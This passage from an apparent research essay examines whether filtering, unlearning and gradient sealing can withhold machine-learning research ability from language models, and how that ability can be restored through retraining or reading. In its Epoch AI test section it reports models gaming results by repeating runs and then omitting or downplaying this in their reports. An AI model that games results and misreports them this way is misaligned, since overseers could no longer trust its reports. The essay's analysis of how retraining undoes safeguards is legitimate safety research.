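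| Method | Completions with the old function | Completions with its replacement | Similarity to the original model's output on unrelated code | HumanEval tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 96.3% | 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 12.9% | 28.1% | 93.0% | 53.1% |
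| Training on random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 0.6% |

Gradient difference gave the best balance between removing the old functions and preserving coding ability. It nearly eliminated the old functions, even in programs the model had not seen during unlearning, and barely affected general coding. On the other two models, it also left HumanEval scores almost unchanged, though similarity on unrelated code fell to 87% and 83%. Training on random labels suppressed the old functions more thoroughly, but only by destroying the model's ability to program.

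Forgetting generalised here but not with scientific claims for three reasons. A function name is a fixed string of characters, while a claim can be worded in many ways. Qwen2.5-Coder also saw each old function in an average of about 38 different programs, compared with about four questions for each scientific claim. Most importantly, the model could write the new function instead and finish the program, and training on the retain set rewarded it for doing so.

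A developer trying to withhold AI research ability would not be satisfied if a model forgot PyTorch but switched to TensorFlow. Liu and colleagues also found that functions which became outdated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those already outdated by then. If current methods are generally harder to remove than those the field has begun to abandon, the methods a developer would most want to withhold would be the hardest to remove. These scores only measure what the models write, so they do not show whether a little retraining would bring the old functions back.

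Another problem is that real requests mix subjects. A programmer might ask for help with a slow file reader in a script that also trains a neural network. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) tested models with prompts that combined a question the model should have forgotten with one it should still answer. The score was the model's average on the questions it should answer minus its average on those it should have forgotten, so 1 would be perfect separation. None of the ten existing methods tested scored above 0.28, and most were close to zero.

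With gradient ascent, a single forget question in a prompt spoiled the answer to the harmless question beside it. Models trained to say "I don't know" had this problem too, and they also sometimes answered a forget question that they would have refused on its own. Jeung and colleagues got better results by training on mixed prompts. Their test used questions about fictional authors, which are much easier to tell apart than a training script and the ordinary code around it.

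### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the forget domain separate from everything else. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology, 3.7% of the text, as the forget domain. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads (which combine information from different words) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units (which then process that information).

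When training on articles labelled as biology, the team updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched those weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The main attraction of this approach for machine learning is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled text from the forget domain also tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, the team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. With the reserved weights deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn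 from all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

The team then retrained the Wikipedia models on biology until they predicted it as well as a model with no restrictions. A model treated with RMU needed 50 training steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The model with deleted weights needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, the same as a model whose training data had excluded biology and neighbouring subjects. If that filtered model stands in for one that never had the knowledge, the ratio *r* is about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for deletion, so deletion met the standard for removal on this measure.

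The model needed only about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on other subjects. But Spanish and English, or biology and history, overlap far less than machine learning and ordinary programming. If the two kinds of code depend on the same skills, the rest of the network will learn those skills from ordinary code, and deleting the reserved weights will not remove them. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run yields two models, one with knowledge of the forget domain and one without, so a company could easily keep the unrestricted one for its own staff.

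Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining with DETER, a method that adds gradient ascent to their document filter. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the loss on a forget set, the most medical quarter of the text they had filtered out. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

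| Parameters (millions) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to more than twentyfold in the largest. RMU added little at any size. By the same ratio *r*, the largest DETER model scores about 20, so it was harder to teach than a model that had never seen the documents. Side effects at that size were small, with the loss on general text rising by only 0.01 and the loss on biology questions rising by less than with token filtering or RMU.

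The program that updates a model's weights keeps running averages of recent gradients. When pretraining and suppression shared these averages, the models looked far worse at medicine at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of retraining. A very poor score immediately after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Sharing the averages also badly hurt the models' performance in biology, and keeping them separate avoided most of this damage.

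In absolute terms, the protection is weak. Two million tokens is about 200 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. DETER's lead over token filtering also disappeared on medical questions with longer retraining. If the same were true for machine learning, an attacker could collect enough free papers in an afternoon. The case for DETER depends on the trend with model size, and four small models are too few to show how far that trend continues.

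### Making a model harder to retrain

The most direct response to retraining is to interfere with it in advance. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient. If the gradient is close to zero, new examples hardly change the weight.

Many language models contain gates, which control how much of a signal passes through a unit. Let *u* be the input to a gate, *φ* the gate's response and *v* the signal entering the layer. The gradient for the gate's weights is then

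*c* × *φ*′(*u*) × *v*

where *φ*′ is the slope of the response and *c* depends on the rest of the network. The response curve is almost flat when *u* is strongly negative. Pushing *u* into that region shrinks the gradient and so slows learning through that gate.

The developer first trains a copy of the model on examples from the forget domain and records which gates open further as it learns. An attacker's training would probably use the same gates. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model to minimise the usual suppression and retention terms, plus a penalty on those gates whenever their inputs are not negative enough.

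The gains over older methods were small. After 125 steps of retraining, an unprotected model with 7 billion parameters scored 65.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and the sealed model scored 34.1%. But RMU kept the score to 34.8%, and all eight older methods kept it to 40% or below. This seems to contradict Deeb and Roger, who recovered most of what RMU had hidden. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues used a weaker attack. They retrained on documents at a single low learning rate, while Deeb and Roger retrained on questions in the same format as the test and chose the learning rate that worked best. The sealed model's low score is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a stronger attack.

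In one experiment, sealing failed almost completely when the developer and the attacker used different data. The team tried to stop Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, from learning facts about fictional authors. After five passes through the attacker's data, an unprotected model scored 91% on a measure of how easily one can extract the answers. The score fell to 45% if the developer had sealed the model using the same facts as the attacker, but was 93% if the developer had used different facts about the same authors. A developer who sealed a model against machine learning could not know which of millions of papers an attacker would choose.

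### Rebuilding what the model has lost

Even if a better method permanently removed every fact in the forget set, an objection from *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* would still apply: a model may rebuild the ability from what it has kept. A fact can be fairly local, but an ability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless. For example, a model that had forgotten every known software exploit might reconstruct one from basic programming concepts.

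The same paper ranks targets by how hard they are to remove. Particular training examples are the easiest. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder, as is knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts. Abilities that no identifiable set of examples accounts for are the hardest. Much of AI research ability belongs in this last group.

Machine learning looks especially exposed because its central methods follow from mathematics that any good coding model would keep. Take a tiny network that multiplies an input *x* by a weight *a*, applies a curve *g*, and multiplies the result by a second weight *b*. If the right answer is *t*, the squared error is

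*E* = (*b* × *g*(*ax*) − *t*)²

The chain rule from introductory calculus shows how the error changes with the first weight:

d*E*/d*a* = 2(*b* × *g*(*ax*) − *t*) × *b* × *g*′(*ax*) × *x*

Subtracting a small multiple of this quantity from *a* usually reduces the error. People train neural networks by doing the same for every weight, layer by layer, which is called backpropagation with gradient descent. A model that had forgotten both terms could derive the procedure from what it knows about calculus and line-fitting. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of the chain rule, which physicists and engineers use every day.

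A model can also check its guesses. A coding agent can train a small network and see within minutes whether the loss falls, whereas someone who reconstructs a method for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory to find out whether it works. Experiments of this size are enough to test many of the practical rules that mathematics does not supply, such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

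Some knowledge would take much more compute to rebuild. If testing a setting on a small network takes six minutes on one chip, testing ten takes one chip-hour. But if a problem appears only in runs that use 10,000 chips for a month, testing ten settings takes about 72 million chip-hours. Unlearning should therefore last longest for findings about very large training runs, and for the record of promising ideas that failed at scale. It would be least effective against the methods in an ordinary textbook. This favours the narrow definition of the forget domain, even though a narrow filter is harder to apply consistently.

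Removing more than that could also make the model less safe to use. *Open Problems* warns that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Likewise, a model that had unlearned how networks memorise their training data might help a hospital build a diagnostic tool without noticing that it was faulty.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes, but does not run, an experiment to test whether AI can make real discoveries. The same experiment could measure how easily a model rebuilds what it has lost. The experimenter removes a result from the model along with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase, supporting step and chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model then has to derive the result again from a list of permitted starting points. One of Yang's examples is a fast algorithm for finding a word in a text, chosen because a computer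 can check the answer.

A version for machine learning might use Adam, a popular rule for updating a network's weights. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. An experimenter could remove all mention of Adam, give the model calculus, Python and a small dataset, and ask for a rule that trains faster than plain gradient descent, scored by training time.

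It would be hard to decide what the closure should include. Running averages are also standard in finance and weather forecasting, and dividing by a measure of typical size is routine in statistics. Including these methods would remove tools that many people need, but leaving them out would mean the model still had every part of Adam and only had to put them together. The computing time it needed to reassemble Adam would be a direct estimate of how long unlearning had held it back.

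## Whether coding and reasoning would survive

The difficulty of removing Adam without removing ordinary statistics affects withholding as a whole. Anyone who expects it to slow AI research and leave a model useful for other work has to accept three claims:

1. AI research ability depends on some knowledge or skill that general coding and reasoning do not need.
2. Filtering, excluding tasks or unlearning can take that part away without taking much else.
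3. A model without it is too weak to do useful research.

It is hard to find knowledge or skills that matter much to AI research, are little used elsewhere, and would be difficult to recover if withheld. A single fact, such as the batch size that suits a certain model, is easy to separate from ordinary programming, but a researcher can look it up or find it by trial. Skill at designing experiments matters much more to research, but chemists and programmers need it too. The best candidate is probably the large body of practical findings about what works in training, since few other fields use it and a model could not rebuild it quickly.

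### How much reasoning depends on code

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically devote 10% to 30% of a general model's pretraining text to code. They do this partly because earlier studies suggested that code improves models' reasoning about other subjects. In 2024, Ma and colleagues found that pretraining on a mixture of text and code improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues later got their best results when code made up about a quarter of the corpus. If every kind of code had this effect, deleting machine learning code might make a model worse at legal reasoning as well as at AI research.

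Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated standalone programs from mixed material, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, in which snippets of code alternate with explanation. Then they trained models with and without the standalone programs, replacing the removed programs with more of the remaining data.

Models trained without the programs did much worse on every programming test but better at difficult mathematics. Including the programs lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by 14% overall, but barely affected scores on school-level word problems. Zhao and colleagues kept the mixed material in both versions of the corpus, and they think earlier studies may have credited code with a benefit that came from this material.

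A developer could therefore probably delete PyTorch's source code and bare training scripts without weakening general reasoning. Deleting notebooks, tutorials and papers is riskier, because they combine code, mathematics and explanation in a way that seems to help reasoning. But other fields produce such text too, so a developer could replace the deleted tutorials with worked examples from physics or economics. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar within mathematics, raising the proportion of highly structured, step-by-step examples without increasing the total amount of mathematics. Scores on hard problems rose substantially, and coding scores fell by only about 1%.

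In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Waheed, Wu and colleagues tested which features of code help models reason. In 3,331 experiments, they fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters on programming exercises whose solutions they had altered, for example by renaming variables, replacing keywords with nonsense words, or adding misleading comments about subjects like astrology. Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and coding tests, and pseudocode or flowcharts could work as well as real programs. If the benefit comes from structure, a program that calculates shipping costs should teach a model about as much general reasoning as one that trains a neural network. Code may not be necessary either. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), models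 first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms got better at particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning.

The effects on individual abilities are less consistent. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score better on science questions and worse on reasoning about physical situations. Results differed even among tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of code correlated with the score at −0.68 on one such test and +0.25 on another. The pattern may well change in larger models. A developer who filters a corpus should check many abilities separately, because an average score can hide a loss in one of them.

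Removing mathematics would be riskier for programming. In another of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, including the mathematical part of the corpus raised competitive programming scores by up to 37% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17%. The broad definition would remove much of this mathematics, which could weaken some kinds of programming even if every ordinary program stayed in the corpus.

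These studies suggest that general reasoning is unlikely to depend on machine learning text in particular. They provide weaker evidence that coding ability would survive. Zhao and colleagues removed all standalone programs at once, so their result doesn't show how much programming ability a model would lose if only the machine learning programs were removed.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

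A different objection is based on correlations between benchmark scores. Models that do well at mathematics usually do well at programming and science too. When many scores are correlated, one number per model can summarise most of the differences between models, and statisticians call the quantity behind that number a general factor. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* relies on a similar regularity to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. If research ability only reflected a single underlying ability, nobody could lower it without lowering the other abilities too.

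However, the scores might rise together only because companies train their models on everything at once. A company with more chips and better data usually improves its model's coding, mathematics and machine learning in the same training run. Suppose that a model's coding score is *M* + *u* and its machine learning score is *M* + *v*. *M* reflects the developer's total resources, and *u* and *v* are unrelated quirks of the model. If *M* has a variance of 9 across models, and *u* and *v* each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is

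9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9

In this example, neither skill improves the other. A developer who left machine learning out of training would lower the second score without changing the first. Similarly, pupils at well-funded schools may do better at both French and chemistry, but cancelling French lessons would not harm their chemistry.

The correlation would also be 0.9 if *M* were a real general ability that both skills drew on, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether it is one. Testing that requires changing the training data and seeing which scores change. The experiment that removed medicine from a model and kept biology did this, and medicine scores fell without a matching fall in biology scores.

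Models with similar overall scores can also differ in particular skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but it scores 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the index. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither developer was trying to make its model uneven. A developer who tried could presumably produce a much larger gap, though perhaps not between two skills as close as programming and machine learning engineering.

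### What each measure could take away

The three measures can remove written findings and some practice, but none would obviously remove judgement, such as recognising when a result is too good to be true. A model can learn that from accounts of failed drug trials or from debugging a payroll system.

A finer breakdown of research would show how much of it each measure could affect. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks, in six categories, covering research at a frontier AI company. It based the list on published work and brainstorming, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Someone could add a second rating for how much machine learning knowledge each task requires. Withholding could reduce automation most on tasks where both ratings are high. If most of the tasks that AI already automates need little machine learning knowledge, withholding would do little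 to slow a laboratory today.

### Where unrestricted models fail

Current models have read the machine learning literature, and they are still poor at independent research. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tests whether a model can carry out a whole machine learning project. The model has to invent a new technique for the training that follows pretraining, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Epoch AI compared its invention with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper and had no internet access. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the model's own method achieves:

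(model's method − baseline) ÷ (SDPO − baseline)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after comparing the methods at similar training times and excluding gains that came from rerunning experiments. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

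Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. Both models recognised this problem in their transcripts and went ahead anyway. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

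Newer models allowed a rough test of whether lack of knowledge was the obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

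This amounts to a small accidental experiment in withholding one paper. Knowing the paper apparently helped Astra, but it didn't make any of the models a competent researcher, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models are also stronger in general. A filter would also remove far more than one paper. Even without it, Fable 5 and Sol presumably knew thousands of others, including some about similar methods. Removing all machine learning literature would have left Sol with nothing to copy if it remembered the methods it copied, but would have made no difference if it found them in the code that came with the task.

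Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. Graders score each result by the percentage of a human employee's requirements it meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In Hong's November tests of six models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

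One failure from the October tests involved both a technical mistake and a general one. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Choosing a sensible limit takes some familiarity with language models, but a careful experimenter in any field would be suspicious if a fifth of the measurements came back blank.

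Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the judges rejected both of the agents' papers.

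*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews identified problems, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found similar problems in older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, which were promising at research that mainly involves writing code but were impatient, managed resources poorly and relied too much on standard templates.

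The next table gives a judgement on whether more knowledge of machine learning would have prevented each failure.

| Failure | Test | Would more knowledge have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Found no method close to SDPO | InnovationEval | Partly. Astra, which had probably seen the paper, did best |
| Repeated runs until one looked good | InnovationEval | No. Both models knew this was misleading |
| Gave up on SDPO after early setbacks | InnovationEval | Partly. Experience with such methods might show when to persist |
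| Treated blank answers as a finding | Epoch AI's own work, October | A little, with the output limit |
| Dropped good ideas because of poor data | Kirgis and colleagues | Probably not |
| Left half the budget unspent | Kirgis and colleagues | No |

Most of these are failures of general research judgement. A biologist who repeated an assay until it worked, or dropped a hypothesis after one badly designed trial, would be making the same mistakes. The tests therefore give little support to the idea that missing machine learning knowledge is what holds models back now. They do support a weaker version of the third claim: a model can be excellent at programming and still too weak to do research alone. Withholding doesn't explain that result, since the models in these tests had no restrictions.

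This could change quickly. The best average score in Epoch AI's work rose from 65% in the October report to 82% in the November report, although the tasks and grading may not be exactly comparable. If general training continues to improve judgement, models may become limited more by their knowledge of machine learning, and withholding that knowledge would then matter more. But a model with excellent judgement might instead work out what it was missing by running its own experiments. No published experiment distinguishes between these possibilities.

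### A project with twenty steps

A simple calculation shows why a limited loss of ability could have a large effect. Suppose a research project has 20 steps, and the model completes each one correctly 98% of the time. The whole project then succeeds with probability

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

Now suppose that four of the steps are specific to machine learning, and that withholding lowers the success rate on each of them to 70%. The project succeeds with probability

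0.98¹⁶ × 0.70⁴ = 0.17

An ordinary 20-step software project includes none of these four steps, so its chance of success stays at 67%. A laboratory would have to start nearly four times as many research projects to complete the same number, and each attempt would use scarce chips. If a human expert did the four steps and also succeeded at each one 98% of the time, the research project's chance of success would return to 67%.

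The result depends heavily on how far the success rates on the four steps fall. At 90% each, the research project would succeed 47% of the time, and at 50% each, 5% of the time. If the measure also lowered the success rate on every general step from 98% to 97%, the software project's chance of success would fall from 67% to 54%, while the research project's would fall only from 17% to 15%. A loss of one percentage point in general coding could easily go unnoticed on a benchmark, but it would make long tasks fail noticeably more often.

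The example assumes that the steps are independent, that one mistake ruins the project and that nobody gets a second try. The last assumption is probably the least realistic. Suppose the model can tell when any of the four steps has failed and can attempt each step up to three times. With a 70% chance per attempt, each step succeeds 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and the project succeeds about 90% of the time (0.973⁴). Most of the benefit of withholding disappears. This would apply to a training script that crashes, because the failure is obvious and another attempt takes little time, but not to a poor choice of research question, which might take months to recognise. Withholding therefore has the most lasting effect on steps whose failures are hard to see.

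The example also assumes that exactly four steps depend on machine learning and that the measure affects only those four. In the five-step arithmetic project, the line between steps that depend on machine learning and steps that don't was less clear.

Having a human do the four steps restores the success rate, but it may not restore the speed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose all 20 steps take a person equally long, and a model works 100 times as fast. If the model does 16 steps and the expert does four, the project finishes

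20 ÷ (4 + 16/100) = 4.8

times as fast as it would with no AI, compared with 100 times if the model did everything. (Real projects would speed up less in both cases, because experiments take time to run.) On this view, withholding would mainly keep people in the loop and hold research to their pace. But that only makes a difference once an unrestricted model can do the four steps well by itself. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models mostly can't do this yet, so a laboratory that withheld machine learning today would lose little that its researchers don't already provide.

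People working with models already do well on machine learning engineering. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. The study doesn't show whether Fable 5's advantage came from better general coding or from knowing more about machine learning. Researchers could use the same design to find out if a developer supplied two versions of one model, trained with and without the withheld material. If people worked almost as fast with the restricted version, withholding would do little to slow a laboratory with expert staff.

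### The trade-off under each definition

The same arithmetic works for comparing the three definitions of machine learning research material. The success rates for single steps in the next table are guesses. Under the narrow definition, which covers only frontier language models, the success rate drops to 70% for only one of the four steps specific to machine learning, because ordinary textbooks and tutorials contain most of the knowledge that a typical project needs. Under the middle definition, the rate drops to 70% for all four steps and to 97.5% for the rest, because numerical code and data analysis overlap with machine learning. Under the broad definition, it drops to 50% for the four steps and to 95% for the rest. The last column assumes that an expert does the four steps with 98% success.

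| Definition | Research project, model alone | Software project | Research project with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withholding | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Narrow | 48% | 67% | 67% |
| Middle | 16% | 60% | 62% |
| Broad | 3% | 36% | 41% |

Zhao and colleagues' results make it likely that general reasoning would survive the narrow and middle definitions, especially if the developer replaced the lost explanations with similar text from other fields. Their results for mathematics are direct evidence that the broad definition would harm some kinds of programming. Any estimate of how much coding ability a model would lose under the middle definition is conjecture, as is every figure for research ability.

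If the guesses are roughly right, the middle definition is the best compromise for a developer worried about models doing research on their own. It cuts the models' success rate at research by about three quarters and the success rate of ordinary software projects by about a tenth. When a laboratory's experts do the specialised steps, only the broad definition greatly reduces the success rate, and it does so by making the model worse at everything else.

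## How the withheld ability could return

A laboratory can restore the model's missing ability so that its staff no longer have to do the specialised steps themselves. It can let the model read the withheld material while it works, train the model on that material or on text written by an unrestricted model, or have the model work out the ideas again. These routes take different amounts of effort and resources, and some people can use all of them while others can use only one or two.

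### Reading papers and code during the task

All three forms of withholding change what is in the weights, so none of them stops a user from pasting a paper into the prompt or a model from finding one by searching. The model can then learn from the paper in context, which was part of Wei's case against filtering. This is also cheap. If a project needs fifty papers of 10,000 tokens each, reading them all once costs $2.50 at an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens.

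How well a model can use withheld information supplied in its prompt depends on how much it already knows. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer easy biology questions when given an abstract, but a whole unfamiliar practice is harder to pick up this way. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language that physicists use for long algebraic calculations. A model with 756 billion parameters and no FORM code in its pretraining data was given about 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words) of documentation on the syntax. It scored more than 20 percentage points below a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 4,633 verified examples. The comparison puts reading at a disadvantage, because a large model could have taken in a full manual. Still, the brief documentation was clearly a poor substitute for training on examples.

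In 2025, Kyle O'Brien thought that this route added little risk, because anyone able to find the right documents for a model could read them directly and would get little extra help from the model. O'Brien has since changed position after finding coding agents enormously helpful for experiments O'Brien already knows how to run. The same is true of machine learning research, because a laboratory's staff have already read the literature and want a model to do the work.

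### A model from 1930 learns some Python

The language model talkie shows how much a model can gain from reading when the gap in its knowledge is enormous. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Nobody had built a digital computer by then, so the model should know nothing about programming. For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of compute on web pages.

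To see whether such models could learn to program from examples, they trained pairs of vintage and modern models with different amounts of compute and gave them the short programming problems in HumanEval. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit if any was correct. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would get credit for a problem 63% of the time.

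The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly and steadily with more compute. Levine and colleagues give the scores only in a chart whose scale ends at 25%, so even the modern models were weak programmers. Every correct answer from a vintage model was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

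That is a real inference about inverse operations, but research requires much more. The decoder has one correct behaviour, which a computer can test immediately. The project on ordering arithmetic problems needs a working training pipeline, several experiments, and a judgement about whether a one-point gain is meaningful.

However, talkie lacks much more than a filtered model would. A model built under the middle definition would have been trained on millions of ordinary programs and plenty of calculus and statistics, so it would be more like a good programmer moving into a new field. Some of talkie's weakness also comes from the quality of its text rather than from missing subjects, because all of the text came from printed pages and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled tests, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human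 transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On basic language understanding and numeracy, talkie and its twin performed similarly.

### Training on the withheld material

Further training brought the two models much closer together. In *talkie-1930-coder* (2026), a developer who publishes as ricdomolm trained talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software, using eight chips and 2,016 training steps. The developer then gave the twin the same training in *talkie-web-coder* and tested both models on 446 faults in real software.

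| | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | English from before 1931 | Web pages |
| Short Python programs, with examples in the prompt | Far below the twin; one-line answers and small edits | Higher, on a chart that ends at 25% |
| Software repairs after further training | 4.48% (average of five runs) | 5.75% (average of three runs) |

The difference amounts to fewer than six repairs out of 446, and talkie's best runs matched the twin's two weaker ones at 23 repairs each. A model that began with almost no knowledge of what a computer was achieved nearly four fifths of the score of one trained on web text. The training also used little data. In *mini-coder*, an earlier project by the same developer, 400,000 similar records came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's records were about as long, it trained on roughly 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the number used in its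 pretraining.

The result is weaker evidence about models that program well, because neither model learned to. The *SWE-Lego* project used the same general kind of training to bring a modern model with 8 billion parameters to 42.2% on the full version of this test. Two models can have similar scores because both have learned the skill or because both have barely begun to learn it. A larger pair of models might show a wider gap. Software repair is also a skill with abundant examples and clear tests.

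Adding specialised knowledge to a model that can already program can cost very little. Dettmers (2026), who develops open coding agents, reports that a couple of GPU-days are enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a private codebase. On that code, the trained model rivals or beats its teacher model. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, two GPU-days cost about $150. However, a research field is much larger than a codebase, and no subject had been filtered out of this model's training data.

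One can estimate the cost for a large model from its original training bill, because the compute for one pass through a text grows in proportion to its length:

cost of retraining = cost of pretraining × (tokens of withheld text ÷ tokens of pretraining text)

If pretraining on the earlier imaginary corpus of 10 trillion tokens took 100 million chip-hours and cost $300 million, training on all 100 billion tokens of machine learning text would take 1 million chip-hours and cost $3 million. Training on 300 million tokens, about the size of the biology retraining set in *Deep Ignorance*, would take 3,000 chip-hours and cost $9,000. This smaller run might restore only part of the ability, since the filtered models in that paper still scored well below the unfiltered one after retraining.

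At $2.50 per project for reading the fifty papers, the $9,000 spent on training becomes the cheaper option after 3,600 projects. Someone with a few dozen projects would put the papers in the prompt. A laboratory with thousands of agents might pass 3,600 projects within days, and its retrained model would probably use the knowledge more fluently.

Further training can defeat all three measures, but some more easily than others. Deeb and Roger recovered most of what unlearning had hidden by training on only a few hundred facts. Filtering lasts longer, and in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments it was ten times as robust to this kind of retraining as a leading unlearning method. If practice tasks were excluded, restoring the ability takes new tasks rather than papers, though language models can now do much of the work of building those tasks.

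### Restoring the knowledge on purpose

O'Brien has proposed a way to use this weakness. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data, midtrain it, and then split it into two versions. The general version would go straight to ordinary assistant training. O'Brien expects this version, which might have knowledge up to the first year of a doctorate, to suit more than 99% of users. The specialist version would first train on the documents the filter removed and any other sensitive material specialists need. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

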